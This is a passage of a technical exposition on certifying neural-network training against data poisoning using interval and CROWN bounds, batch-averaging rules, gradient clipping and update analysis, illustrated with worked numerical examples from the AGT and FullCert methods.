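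Computing these bounds directly can fail because, as Lorenz and colleagues note, exp(z) becomes infinite on a computer for z above 88 and zero for z below −104. Ordinary training avoids the problem by subtracting the largest logit from all of them, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Intervals need more than one offset because the lower and upper bounds use different ends of the logit intervals. Suppose there are two classes, with the first logit in [−10, 0] and the second in [−10, 200]. The upper bound on p₁ uses the values 0 and −10. Subtracting 200, the largest possible logit, from both makes both exponentials zero, so the fraction becomes 0/0. FullCert therefore gives each bound its own offset, equal to the largest logit value used in that bound. Here that offset is 0, which gives an upper bound of about 0.99995.

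### Probabilities that no longer sum to one

Together, the probability intervals form a box, and almost none of the points in it are probability distributions. In the ten-class example, the upper limits add up to 4.51 and the lower limits to 0.15, while true probabilities add up to 1. If one class reaches 0.451, the other nine have only 0.061 each.

Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 wouldn't tighten any single interval here. With nine classes at their lower limits, the tenth could reach 0.867, well above its upper limit of 0.451. The bounds become loose when backpropagation adds the components of the gradient together. The components of the true gradient p − y always sum to 0, since p and y each sum to 1. For example, a hidden unit that feeds all ten logits through weights of 1 raises or lowers them together, which doesn't change the probabilities, so the gradient for this unit is exactly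 0. Interval arithmetic adds the ten intervals as if they were unrelated and returns [−0.85, 3.51]. If the adversary can also replace the label, it returns [−9.85, 4.51], because the intervals don't include the constraint that a sample has exactly one label.

More classes make this worse. The absolute differences between two probability distributions, summed over all classes, can total at most 2. But with logits in [−1, 1], the widths of the probability intervals sum to 1.52 for two classes, 4.36 for ten and 6.81 for a hundred.

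A binary classifier usually has a single logit z, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of one class. The gradient is sigmoid(z) − y, which rises with z, so evaluating it at both ends of the interval for z gives an exact range. Because the gradient has only one component, the interval loses no constraint between components. Sosnin and colleagues report weaker guarantees for multi-class problems than for regression or binary classification, and attribute this to the loose interval relaxation of multi-class cross-entropy. Losing the constraint between components must account for part of that looseness.

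Another part comes from the logits, which depend on the same hidden units. If poisoning moves ten equal logits up or down together by as much as 1, every probability stays at exactly 0.1, but the closed form still gives [0.015, 0.451]. The formula depends only on the differences between logits, and separate intervals overestimate the range of these differences. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore writes the closed form in terms of limits on the differences, which may be tighter than those implied by the separate logit intervals. CROWN could supply such limits, since the difference between two logits is also a weighted sum of the last hidden layer.

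### Back through the layers

Interval backpropagation began as a way to check explanations. Many explanation methods use the gradient with respect to the *input* to show which features a prediction depends on, and small changes to the input or the weights can distort the result. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) bounds this distortion by putting intervals on the inputs and weights and passing them forwards and then backwards through the network. AGT extends this method to gradients with respect to the weights, which are used in training. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also uses interval arithmetic to bound input gradients. In programming-language research, Jacob Laurel and colleagues have bounded derivatives through static analysis of automatic differentiation, which deep-learning libraries use to compute gradients.

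These bounds were already loose in the work on explanations. In tests on financial and medical data, Wicker and colleagues obtained useful certificates only for networks they had trained with a penalty on the width of the gradient intervals. Sosnin and colleagues later trained a medical image classifier the same way before fine-tuning it on data that might be poisoned.

To state the recursion, let d⁽ᵏ⁾ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pre-activations of layer k. At the last layer, this is the loss gradient from above. Each earlier layer follows from

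d⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = σ′(ẑ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ⊙ ((W⁽ᵏ⁾)ᵀ ⊗ d⁽ᵏ⁾)

where σ′ is the derivative of the activation function and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The gradients for the parameters of layer k are

∂L/∂W⁽ᵏ⁾ = d⁽ᵏ⁾ ⊗ (z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)ᵀ and ∂L/∂b⁽ᵏ⁾ = d⁽ᵏ⁾

All the operations are sound, so the result contains every possible gradient. But the recursion uses weights, pre-activations and activations from the forward pass. Interval arithmetic treats each of them as independent of d⁽ᵏ⁾, even though d⁽ᵏ⁾ depends on them.

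Backpropagation multiplies by the transposed weight matrices, so the weights from the forward pass appear again. A hidden unit's gradient is the sum, over the units it feeds, of the connecting weight times the receiving unit's gradient. Reusing the weights does not loosen the bounds in the first training step, when the weights are exact, but it can from the second step on. Suppose a unit with activation 1 feeds an output with target 0 through a weight v in [−0.1, 0.3]. The output is v, the loss gradient is 2v, and the unit's gradient is v · 2v = 2v², which lies in [0, 0.18]. Interval arithmetic multiplies [−0.1, 0.3] by [−0.2, 0.6] and returns [−0.06, 0.18], which includes negative values that 2v² cannot take.

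Backpropagation uses the pre-activations again in the derivative of the ReLU, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. If the forward bounds don't determine whether the unit is active, the derivative's interval is [0, 1]. Multiplying an interval by [0, 1] extends it only as far as zero, so [3, 5] becomes [0, 5], while [−2, 10] stays the same. The intervals also allow a large activation with a derivative of 0, even though an inactive unit always has an activation of 0.

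A weaker adversary doesn't narrow the derivative interval of a unit that stays undecided. A pre-activation in [−0.001, 0.001] gives the same derivative interval as one in [−100, 100]. This isn't only an artefact of intervals, since a tiny shift in the data can switch such a unit on or off and move its gradient between 0 and 5. For this step, the number of undecided units matters, not the width of their pre-activation intervals.

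The gradient for a weight is the activation at the start of its connection times the gradient at its end, so an outer product gives all the weight gradients. In the first training step, the weights are still exact, so Rump's fast multiplication is exact in the forward pass. In the outer product, however, both factors can already be uncertain. In the small network, one of these products is [0, 4] times [−10, 2]. The endpoint rule gives [−40, 8], while Rump's formula gives [−40, 24]. Rump's formula also saves little computation here, because each entry of an outer product is a single product with no sum. The endpoint rule needs only four ordinary outer products and a comparison for all the entries.

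Sosnin and colleagues note that interval and CROWN bounds tend to loosen exponentially as networks get deeper, and uncertainty in the features has to pass through the layers twice, once forward and once backward.

### The gradients of the small network

Interval arithmetic bounds the gradient for the output weight −1, which multiplies the first hidden unit, by [0, 4] × [−10, 2] = [−40, 8]. The true range is [−40, 0]. The unit's activation is never negative and the true loss gradient is always negative, so their product can't be positive, and it reaches −40 when both inputs are 2. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the step can only raise this weight or leave it unchanged. The interval [−40, 8] also allows the step to lower the weight, so it doesn't determine even the direction of the change. The value 8 would require an activation of 4 and an output of 2, but the output is −4 whenever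 this unit's activation is 4.

Better forward bounds help a great deal. CROWN bounds the output by [−4, 1], which makes the loss gradient [−10, 0]. The following table shows the gradients for all six weights:

| Weight | Intervals throughout | CROWN forwards, intervals backwards | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight −1 | [−40, 8] | [−40, 0] | [−40, 0] |
| Output weight 1 | [−20, 4] | [−20, 0] | [−6.25, 0] |
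| Either weight into the first hidden unit | [−4, 20] | [0, 20] | [0, 20] |
| Either weight into the second hidden unit | [−20, 4] | [−20, 0] | [−20, 0] |

(The true gradients in the last row come arbitrarily close to −20 without reaching it, because the second unit switches off when the two inputs are equal.)

Plain intervals don't determine the sign of any gradient, while CROWN determines all of them. But CROWN can't fix the bound on the gradient for the output weight 1, because the error there arises in the backward pass. This weight multiplies the activation of the second hidden unit, which is large only if x₂ is small, while the output is far below the target only if x₂ is large. The most negative gradient the adversary can reach for this weight is −6.25, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.75, where the activation is 1.25 and the loss gradient is −5. Interval arithmetic multiplies the largest activation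 by the most negative loss gradient and gives a lower bound of −20.

CROWN determines the signs partly because its upper bound on the output happens to equal the target. If every weight may also be off by 0.1, as it might be in the second training step, the combined CROWN and interval bound on the output is [−4.84, 1.21], which extends past the target. The bound on the gradient for the output weight −1 is then about [−51.4, 1.8], which extends slightly above zero and so leaves the sign uncertain again. Intervals alone give [−51.4, 12.5], and the true range is [−51.4, 0].

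Changing the loss makes an even bigger difference here. With the hinge loss and exact weights, plain intervals give the correct range for all six gradients, including [−4, 0] and [−2, 0] for the two output weights. The true loss gradient is the constant −1, so the intervals lose no precision by treating it as independent of the activations. It would not be constant if some permitted inputs pushed the output past the margin.

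### Why AGT doesn't use straight lines backwards

CROWN works for any chain of functions that straight lines can bound from above and below. Sosnin and colleagues note that, for many losses, it could therefore treat the forward and backward passes as one long computation, which would preserve some of the dependence that intervals lose. In their experiments, however, the tightest bounds came from using intervals for the backward pass and either intervals or CROWN for the forward pass. They explain that linear bounds on the loss gradient tend to be loose, and cite Wei and colleagues for the claim that linear bounds on the softmax may be orders of magnitude looser than the constant bounds [0, 1].

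A sloped line can do worse than a constant because errors build up when a method replaces one piece of a function at a time. The linear bounds here come from earlier work on verifying transformers, the networks behind language models. To bound a probability from above, that method first replaces each exponential in the denominator with a line below it, then replaces the reciprocal of the sum with a line above it. With ten logits in [−1, 1], each difference between logits lies in [−2, 2]. The line for each exponential reaches 0 at the left end, where the true value is 0.135. The denominator has nine of these exponentials, so its smallest possible value drops from 2.218 to 1. The resulting upper bound on the probability varies between 0.80 and 1 over the box, which is always worse than the constant 0.451 from the closed form.

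Wei and colleagues tested the bounds on randomly generated logits, each of which could move by 1 in either direction. For classes with low probability, the linear upper bound was, on average, at least ten times as far above the true probability as the closed-form constant. The linear lower bound was tighter than the constant one. Because AGT uses the closed-form constants in the backward pass, this comparison supports its choice, but not quite the reason given for it. The formulas for the linear bounds in the test keep them between 0 and 1, so they can't be looser than [0, 1].

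To remedy this, they also derive curved bounds for the whole softmax and only then replace each curve with a flat plane that touches it, so they make a linear approximation once instead of at every stage. They tested these bounds on image classifiers that use the softmax in their inner layers. On a medium-sized network, with each pixel allowed to shift by about 5 brightness levels out of 256, the older linear bounds certified 30.0% of 500 test images and the best new bounds certified 71.6%. The weights were fixed in these tests, but they are intervals in AGT's backward pass. Interval weights made CROWN less precise even in the forward pass, so it is unclear whether the newer bounds would beat plain intervals in the backward pass.

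## Averaging a batch in which only some samples are poisoned, and clipping gradients

After backpropagation, every sample in the batch has an interval for each entry of its gradient. Training then averages the gradients to get the descent direction. Averaging uses only addition and division by a known number, so interval arithmetic can do it exactly if the terms vary independently. But the terms are dependent when the adversary can alter at most n samples, because once n are altered, the rest must be clean.

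Under the bounded model, each entry of a sample's gradient has two intervals. The clean interval, with upper bound uᵢ for sample i, allows only for uncertain parameters. The poisoned interval, with upper bound ũᵢ, also allows for changes to the sample. A plain average of the poisoned intervals is sound, but it allows for an adversary who alters all b samples at once. This suits FullCert, whose adversary can do that, but AGT's adversary usually can't. If the adversary can alter at most n = 5 samples in a batch of b = 100, and each alteration raises its sample's bound by the same amount, the plain average overstates the effect of the tampering by a factor of 20.

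Checking every possible choice of altered samples would take too long, since there are about 75 million ways to pick 5 samples from 100. Sosnin and colleagues instead treat each coordinate (entry) of the gradient separately. For a single coordinate, ranking the samples is enough to find the worst choice.

### Three rules for one coordinate

Removal is the simplest case. Suppose for now that the parameters are exact, so that each gradient is a single number. Deleting the smallest number in a list never lowers the mean of the others, so the adversary raises the mean most by deleting the n smallest gradients. If the parameters are uncertain, any b − n gradients still add up to no more than the b − n largest clean bounds. The upper limit on the descent direction is therefore

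removal: (sum of the b − n largest uᵢ) / (b − n)

The divisor is b − n because only b − n samples remain in the batch. The rule applies only when n is smaller than b, since an empty batch has no average.

For bounded changes, suppose the adversary alters exactly n samples. This also covers altering fewer, because leaving a sample as it is counts as a permitted change. Each altered gradient is at most ũᵢ and every other gradient is at most uᵢ. The total is therefore at most the sum of all the clean bounds plus the increases ũᵢ − uᵢ for the altered samples. No choice of n samples can add more than the n largest increases, which gives

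bounded change: (sum of all uᵢ + sum of the n largest ũᵢ − uᵢ) / b

Substitution requires clipping. Before averaging, training cuts every entry of every per-sample gradient to the range [−κ, κ], where κ is a positive number that the developer chooses. A new sample then contributes at most κ, whatever it contains. The b − n original samples that remain contribute at most the b − n largest clean bounds, where uᵢ now bounds the clipped gradient:

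substitution: (sum of the b − n largest uᵢ + nκ) / b

This is a weighted average of κ and the removal limit for clipped gradients, so it is never below the removal limit. It also covers an adversary who only adds samples. Adding a gradient of κ or deleting the smallest gradient never lowers the mean, so the mean is largest when the adversary adds and deletes as many samples as allowed. The add-only case matters because Sosnin and colleagues, in the first AGT paper, define their unbounded adversary as one who can add samples, remove samples or do both.

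The lower limits mirror the upper ones. They use the smallest lower bounds, the most negative changes, and −κ in place of κ.

In an implementation of these rules, "largest" must mean the largest signed value, although the longer AGT paper describes the ranking as being by magnitude. Suppose two samples have upper bounds of 0.1 and −0.4, and the adversary can remove one. Ranking by absolute value would give an upper limit of −0.4, but removing the sample with the −0.4 bound leaves a mean of up to 0.1. In the same paper's proof for removal, one sum runs over all b samples when it should stop at b − n, though the theorem itself has the correct sum. If every bound were −1, the sum in the proof would give −b/(b − n), which is below the true mean of −1.

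The ranking adds little computation. Sosnin and colleagues say it takes order b computation for each coordinate and note that graphics processors can handle many coordinates at once. But it requires separate gradient bounds for each sample, while ordinary training doesn't need per-sample gradients because backpropagation can sum them over the batch as it goes.

The bounded rule also adapts to other budgets. In Ooi's student thesis, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, the adversary can alter the features of m samples and the labels of n samples in each batch. Ooi applies the rule with the m + n largest increases. This is sound because at most m + n samples change, but it treats each of them as if both its features and its label could change. With m = n = 1, the bound allows for four alterations, although the adversary can make only two.

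### Four samples, one of them altered

Suppose a batch has four samples, the adversary can alter one, and κ is 1. For one coordinate, the upper bounds are:

| Sample | Clean bound | Poisoned bound | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The rules give these upper limits on the average:

| Rule | Calculation | Upper limit |
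|---|---|---|
| No tampering in this batch | 0.5 / 4 | 0.125 |
| Removal | (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 3 | 0.2 |
| Bounded change | (0.5 + 0.5) / 4 | 0.25 |
| Plain average of the poisoned bounds | (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 | 0.375 |
| Substitution | (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1) / 4 | 0.4 |

Tampering raises the limit by 0.125 under the bounded rule and by 0.25 under the plain average. The bounded rule picks sample 3, which has the largest increase. Picking sample 1, which has the highest poisoned bound, would give (0.5 + 0.3)/4 = 0.2, which is too low to be sound.

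Substitution gives a higher limit than the plain average, but it covers an adversary who can replace one sample with anything, whereas the plain average covers an adversary who can make small changes to all four. Using the plain average to cover substitution would mean setting all four gradients to κ, which gives a limit of 1.

With the same clipping, substitution can never give a tighter limit than bounded changes, because a poisoned bound can't exceed κ. Either removal or bounded changes can give the tighter limit. If every increase in the example were only 0.1, the bounded rule would give 0.15, below the 0.2 for removal. On the larger of their two half-moons datasets (the interleaved arcs), Sosnin and colleagues found that removal gave the tightest bounds. They attribute this to removal using only gradients already in the batch, whereas the other rules have to allow for gradients that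 no existing sample has. The example suggests that this ordering depends on how far the permitted changes can move a gradient compared with how much the clean gradients differ.

### A different culprit for every coordinate

Each rule finds the worst samples for one coordinate, and AGT applies it to every coordinate separately. The box of limits therefore allows the adversary to alter one sample for the first parameter and a different one for the second, although a real adversary has to use the same altered samples for every parameter.

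Suppose the four samples above have increases of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 in a second coordinate. Altering sample 3 raises the averages of the two coordinates by at most 0.125 and 0.025, and altering sample 1 raises them by at most 0.075 and 0.15. The box takes the larger limit for each coordinate, so it allows rises of 0.125 and 0.15 together. Each rise may be possible on its own, so the separate limits could be exact. The looseness is due to wrapping, because the box includes the corner where both rises occur.

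This effect can cancel the entire benefit of counting the altered samples. Take a linear model with one weight for each of 100 product categories, trained with squared error on a batch that holds one sample from each category. Each sample affects only its own category's weight, so an adversary who can shift one label can move only one weight. But the bounded rule considers the worst sample separately for each weight, so it lets all 100 weights move at once and gives the same box as the plain average.

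Summed over all coordinates, the rises the box permits are at most what the adversary could achieve by altering every sample. Altering only the n most damaging samples achieves at least n/b of that total. So if the per-sample bounds are exact, the box overstates the total rise by a factor of at most b/n, which is 100 in the category example.

Both AGT papers acknowledge this looseness. Sosnin and colleagues say that no practical attack could cause the worst case at every parameter at once, and that useful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

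Larger batches tighten the bounds because n altered samples make up a smaller share of the average. Ooi notes that the bounds become arbitrarily tight as the batch grows if n stays fixed. An experiment in the thesis fits this. On half-moons data with up to 20 altered samples, a single model's predictions were provably stable across 75% of the test space with 10,000 training samples and 93% with 50,000. Splitting the 50,000 samples among ten models that vote on each prediction reduced the stable share to 82%, which Ooi attributes mainly to each model having less data.

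However, a larger batch doesn't average away uncertainty that is already in the parameters. If the current weights make every clean gradient uncertain by 0.2, the interval for their mean is also uncertain by 0.2, whatever the batch size, though the true mean is sometimes much more certain. Suppose a linear model has two weights and squared error, and the batch has two samples with inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their gradients for the first weight are 2(w₁ + w₂ − y) and 2(w₁ − w₂ − y′), and w₂ cancels when we average them. If w₁ is exact and w₂ may be off by 0.1, the true average is therefore exact. The interval average may still be off by 0.2, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both samples share the same w₂.

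### A fresh budget for every batch

AGT also applies the budget n to each batch separately. This does not loosen the enclosure for a single step. Over several steps, however, the enclosure covers an adversary that can make up to n alterations in every batch, which is much stronger than one limited to n in total.

Clipping makes the difference easy to estimate. Altering one sample changes its clipped gradient by at most 2κ in each coordinate, so it changes the average by at most 2κ/b. With κ = 1, b = 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, one altered sample can directly move a parameter by at most 0.002 in one step. In the first section's example of ten such batches with n = 5, the fifty alterations that AGT allows in one pass could directly shift a parameter by up to 0.1, compared with 0.01 for five alterations in the whole dataset. Neither figure includes the indirect effects of the alterations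 on later gradients.

With several passes through the data, the enclosure allows for an adversary with still more freedom. AGT doesn't record which samples the adversary altered in the first pass, so the enclosure includes training runs where a sample is clean in one pass and poisoned in the next. No single tampered dataset could produce these runs. An optimization program that encodes all of training can rule them out by using one binary variable per sample and a single budget for the whole dataset.

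A certificate for the whole dataset can therefore be read as covering either up to n alterations in every batch or any n alterations in the dataset. The first can allow far more alterations in total. The household electricity data has about two million samples, and Sosnin and colleagues usually trained on it in batches of 10,000. A budget of n = 100 is 1% of each batch and allows around 20,000 alterations in one pass. If the altered samples can be anywhere in the dataset, however, the certificate covers only 100 of them, or about 0.005% of the dataset.

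The two readings agree in two cases. If n equals the batch size, the adversary can alter every sample, and the certificate covers the entire dataset. Sosnin and colleagues still obtained informative error bounds in this case on the electricity data, for small shifts. If each batch is the whole dataset, n per batch also means n per dataset. In their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each of the three training steps used all 60,000 images. Even then, the enclosure allows the altered samples to differ from step to step.

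Sosnin and colleagues suggest a statistical guarantee for an adversary who can't see the data order. In the example with ten batches of 100 and n = 5, suppose the batches are random and the adversary alters ten samples. The chance that more than five of them land in the same batch is about 0.13%. With twenty altered samples, it may be as high as 10%. A probabilistic guarantee could therefore cover about twice as many samples as the certain one here, but covering four times as many could mean accepting a risk as high as 10%. Reshuffling the data before each pass would add a new chance of failure.

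For removal, the rule also assumes that the batch shrinks and every other sample stays in its original batch. If a developer deletes some data and retrains with a program that refills the batches, later samples move into earlier batches, and the certificate no longer applies.

### Why arbitrary samples force clipping

Without clipping, one sample with arbitrary values can shift the average gradient by any amount. In the one-weight model from the first section, with w = 1, a sample with x = 1 and a label of minus one million has a gradient of about two million. In a batch of 100, this sample shifts the average by about 20,000, and a more extreme label would shift it further.

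If the adversary's samples must come from a bounded domain, their gradients may be bounded even without clipping. In logistic regression on pixel brightness between 0 and 1, each entry of the gradient is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability and y is 0 or 1. Each entry always lies between −1 and 1, so clipping at κ = 1 changes nothing. Sosnin and colleagues use a bounded domain for new samples when they express training as an exact optimization problem. In a deep network, however, a limit derived from the domain could be very large, because the gradient also contains products of weights and activations.

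The substitution guarantee holds only if training actually clips every per-sample gradient, including those of clean samples, because the training program can't distinguish them from poisoned ones. Clipping is optional in the bounded model.

Many training programs clip the averaged gradient instead of the per-sample gradients. This limits the descent direction to [−κ, κ], but the bound is no tighter when n is small. A single extreme sample can push the unclipped average beyond κ, so one altered sample can move the clipped average as far as fifty can. With per-sample clipping, one altered sample out of 100 can move the average by at most 0.02κ.

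### Clipping entries or clipping the norm

Clipping limits each gradient entry separately to [−κ, κ]. The clipped value never falls as the entry rises, so clipping both ends of an interval gives the exact range of clipped values. For instance, with κ = 1, [−0.3, 5] becomes [−0.3, 1].

The clean bounds must also be clipped. If a gradient is exactly −5 and κ = 1, the clipped gradient is −1, so −5 would be an unsound upper bound. The theorem in the longer AGT paper reuses symbols defined earlier for unclipped gradients, but its proof redefines them for clipped ones. Sosnin and colleagues state the clipping explicitly in the first paper's theorem.

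Clipping also limits the error caused by loose bounds earlier in the step. In the small network from the previous sections, intervals bounded one gradient by [−40, 8], while its true range was [−40, 0]. Clipping with κ = 1 turns these into [−1, 1] and [−1, 0]. The sign is still uncertain, but the upper bound now exceeds the true maximum by 1 instead of 8.

The more common method clips the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of the whole gradient vector. It is standard in differentially private training, which adds noise to protect the privacy of individual records. If the gradient g is longer than a limit C, the method scales it down to length C:

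clip(g) = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖₂)

Norm clipping preserves the gradient's direction, while entrywise clipping can change it. With both limits set to 1, norm clipping turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), and entrywise clipping turns it into (1, 1). Sosnin and colleagues nevertheless clip entry by entry because that suits intervals better, as deriving an interval bound for norm clipping shows.

Suppose each entry gⱼ lies in [lⱼ, uⱼ]. The direct approach bounds the scaling factor first, then multiplies it by each entry's interval. This suffers from dependency loss, because gⱼ also contributes to the norm. To avoid it, let R be the length of the vector formed by all the *other* entries. The clipped value of entry j is then

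gⱼ · min(1, C / √(gⱼ² + R²))

For a fixed R, this never decreases as gⱼ rises. For a fixed gⱼ, a larger R moves it towards zero or leaves it unchanged. Inside a box, gⱼ and R can vary independently. R is smallest, at R_min, when every other entry is as close to zero as its interval permits, and largest, at R_max, when every other entry is as far from zero as possible. The limits are therefore:

- upper limit: set gⱼ = uⱼ, with R = R_min if uⱼ is positive and R = R_max if it is negative
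- lower limit: set gⱼ = lⱼ, with R = R_max if lⱼ is positive and R = R_min if it is negative

Each limit is exact for its own coordinate, because some gradient in the box reaches it. Suppose C = 1, the first entry is exactly 3, and the second lies in [0, 4]. The norm is between 3 and 5, so the scaling factor is between 1/5 and 1/3. The direct approach gives [0, 1.33] for the second clipped entry, although no entry of a vector of length 1 can exceed 1. The formula above gives [0, 0.8].

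The first clipped entry lies in [0.6, 1], even though the original entry was exact. Norm clipping spreads uncertainty from each entry to all the others, which entrywise clipping never does. The box is also too large, because its corner (1, 0.8) has length 1.28, while every clipped gradient in this example has length 1.

The problem grows with the number of parameters. After norm clipping, the gradient of an arbitrary sample can lie anywhere in a ball of radius C. The smallest box around this ball is [−C, C] in each of the d coordinates. At a corner, every entry is C or −C, so the distance from the centre is

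√(C² + C² + … + C²) = C√d

The box therefore reaches √d times as far from the center as the ball, or 100 times as far for a model with 10,000 parameters. Even in ten dimensions, the ball fills only 0.25% of the box's volume.

With entrywise clipping, the set of possible clipped gradients can be exactly a box. In linear regression, for example, an arbitrary sample can produce any gradient v, because the adversary can set the input x to v and choose the label y so that 2(w·x − y) equals 1. Clipping then maps the set of all vectors to the box with [−κ, κ] in every coordinate, so the interval bound for a single arbitrary sample is exact.

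The substitution rule also works with norm clipping if C replaces κ and the clean bounds come from the formula above. But C usually needs to be larger than κ, and a fair comparison must account for this. Suppose an honest gradient has 10,000 entries, all of size 0.01. Its length is 1, so clipping leaves it unchanged with κ = 0.01 or C = 1. The rule then allows a new sample to contribute up to 0.01 in each coordinate with entrywise clipping and up to 1 with norm clipping. If the honest gradient is concentrated in a single entry, C can be as small as κ, so norm clipping doesn't have this disadvantage.

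### Choosing the clipping level

A small κ limits what a new sample can do, but it also cuts down honest gradients. Suppose the four clean values from the earlier example are exact gradients and the adversary can replace one sample:

| κ | Average without tampering | Range after one replacement | Width divided by the untampered average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | [−0.2, 0.4] | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.125 | [−0.025, 0.225] | 2 |
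| 0.2 | 0.1 | [0, 0.175] | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | [0, 0.1] | 2 |

Lowering κ from 1 to 0.3 makes the range less than half as wide without changing any clean gradient, because none is larger than 0.3 in magnitude. At 0.2, clipping starts to shrink clean gradients, but the average can no longer be negative. By 0.1, every clean gradient has become 0.1 or −0.1, so only the signs matter, and three are positive and one is negative. Lowering κ further would shrink the average and the range in proportion, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

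For exact gradients, the width of the range is

(2nκ + sum of the n largest gradients − sum of the n smallest gradients) / b

The gradients here are clipped, so the width is between 2nκ/b and 4nκ/b. Once κ exceeds every clean gradient, raising it further only helps the adversary.

The best value depends on the typical size of the gradients, which differs between models and datasets. In the longer AGT paper, Sosnin and colleagues list values from 0.02 for a film-review classifier to 0.9 for a retinal-scan classifier. In the first paper, they use 0.05 for an experiment with arbitrary samples in the electricity data.

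Both papers also report that, for the retinal scans, *increasing* κ can improve certified accuracy at the expense of ordinary accuracy. The substitution rule would suggest the opposite, since a larger κ widens the bounds and distorts honest training less. The statement would make sense if it meant clipping more strongly, that is, lowering κ. A larger κ could also speed up learning enough to outweigh the wider bounds, but then ordinary accuracy should have improved too.

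Like the learning rate, κ is a hyperparameter, so the developer has to fix it in advance or choose it from trusted data. Otherwise, the adversary could add samples with large gradients to make the developer choose a high κ.

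## The parameter update and why interval bounds can only widen

The last operation of the training step subtracts α times the descent direction from the parameters. Suppose a parameter lies between θ_L and θ_U, and its entry in the descent direction lies between Δ_L and Δ_U. Interval subtraction pairs opposite ends:

new lower limit: θ_L − αΔ_U

new upper limit: θ_U − αΔ_L

Both AGT and FullCert update their boxes this way.

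In the one-weight model from the first section, the poisoned first step leaves w in [1.2, 1.4]. The next batch holds only the clean sample (1, 2), whose gradient 2(w − 2) lies in [−1.6, −1.2]. With α = 0.1, the interval update gives [1.32, 1.56]. The actual update is w − 0.2(w − 2) = 0.8w + 0.4, which gives [1.36, 1.52]. The clean step narrows the true range from a width of 0.2 to 0.16, but the interval bound widens to 0.24.

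This happens at every step. Subtracting the new lower limit from the new upper one gives (θ_U − θ_L) + α(Δ_U − Δ_L), and halving both sides gives the identity that Lorenz and colleagues derive in the FullCert paper:

new radius = old radius + α · (radius of the descent direction)

A radius is never negative, so no step can narrow the box, whatever the model, loss or data. The box keeps its width only when the interval for the descent direction has zero width, for instance when clipping sets both of its endpoints to κ. Tighter gradient bounds from CROWN or a better matrix product can only slow the widening.

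### Real runs converge while the box widens

A quadratic loss shows how much precision the update loses. Let the loss be ½h(w − c)², where c is the optimum and h is the curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as w moves. The gradient is h(w − c), so the update is

w′ = w − αh(w − c) = (1 − αh)w + αhc

Two runs on the same data that start a distance s apart are |1 − αh|s apart after one step, so training brings them closer together whenever αh is between 0 and 2. In interval arithmetic, a weight with radius r has a gradient with radius hr, so the new radius is (1 + αh)r. With αh = 0.1, fifty steps multiply the true spread by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and the interval's radius by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

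The old weight appears twice in the update, once on its own and once inside the gradient. A higher weight has a higher gradient, so the update subtracts more from it. Interval subtraction loses this link, so its upper bound combines the highest weight with the lowest gradient, though no single weight has both. Rewriting the update as (1 − αh)w solves the problem here, but a network's gradient is not a simple multiple of the weight. Affine forms keep the link through shared symbols, and MIBP-Cert keeps it by including the update in its optimization problem.

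Suppose training starts from exact parameters and the adversary can shift the gradient by up to p at every step. The true radius then levels off at p/h, because the pull towards the optimum eventually balances the adversary's push. The interval radius after T steps is

(p/h) · ((1 + αh)ᵀ − 1)

With αh = 0.1 and T = 50, this is about 116p/h, or 117 times the true radius at that point.

With many parameters, the interval can grow much faster. For example, a linear model might have 100 weights, squared error, and inputs that are all 1 or −1, with features that are uncorrelated across the batch. If every weight may be off by r, interval arithmetic lets each prediction be off by 100r and each gradient entry by 200r, and averaging the batch doesn't reduce this. With α = 0.01, every radius triples at each step, so after ten steps the intervals are about 59,000 times as wide as at the start. In exact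 arithmetic, the effects of the other 99 weights cancel across the batch, and each weight's spread shrinks by 2% per step. The faster growth of intervals with more weights may partly explain why Sosnin and colleagues found looser bounds for wider networks on the electricity data.

The pull towards a common point also occurs with losses other than quadratics. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use a 2016 result by Moritz Hardt, Ben Recht and Yoram Singer, who showed that a small enough gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two parameter vectors further apart. If training uses one sample per step, two runs that differ in one sample can therefore move apart only at the steps that use that sample. Their losses on any test point differ by at most 2L² times the sum of the learning rates at those steps, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters. If training uses the sample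 only once, at learning rate α, the limit stays at 2L²α however long training continues, whereas interval bounds can keep widening during the later clean steps.

### Where FullCert's convergence argument breaks

Lorenz and colleagues ask in the FullCert paper whether training on boxes can converge. Poisoning or loose bounds might prevent it. A certifier with exact bounds would converge if and only if ordinary gradient descent converges on every permitted dataset, so they focus on the looseness.

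Their argument is a proof sketch that adapts Léon Bottou's 1998 analysis of gradient descent. It covers full-batch training on a convex loss and makes three assumptions: the gradient is zero only at a single optimum θ*, gradients are bounded, and the learning rate decreases but stays above zero. The argument tracks the squared distance to the optimum, D = (θ − θ*)². Substituting the update gives

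D_new − D_old = −2α(θ − θ*)g + α²g²

where g is the gradient. The assumptions keep the second term under control, so convergence depends on the first term being negative. For a single parameter value it is, because the gradient of a convex loss is positive above the optimum and negative below it, which makes (θ − θ*)g positive.

For a box, the product stays positive only while the box excludes the optimum. Take h = 1 and an optimum at 0. For the box [1, 3], the gradient also lies in [1, 3], so the product of weight and gradient lies in [1, 9]. For [−1, 3], the product's interval is [−3, 9]. The −3 comes from pairing a weight of 3 with a gradient of −1, which would push the weight further from the optimum. Poisoned datasets can have different optima, so in general the product's interval can include negative values once the parameter box overlaps the set of possible optima.

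With α = 0.1, the box [1, 3] evolves as follows:

| Step | Interval box | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
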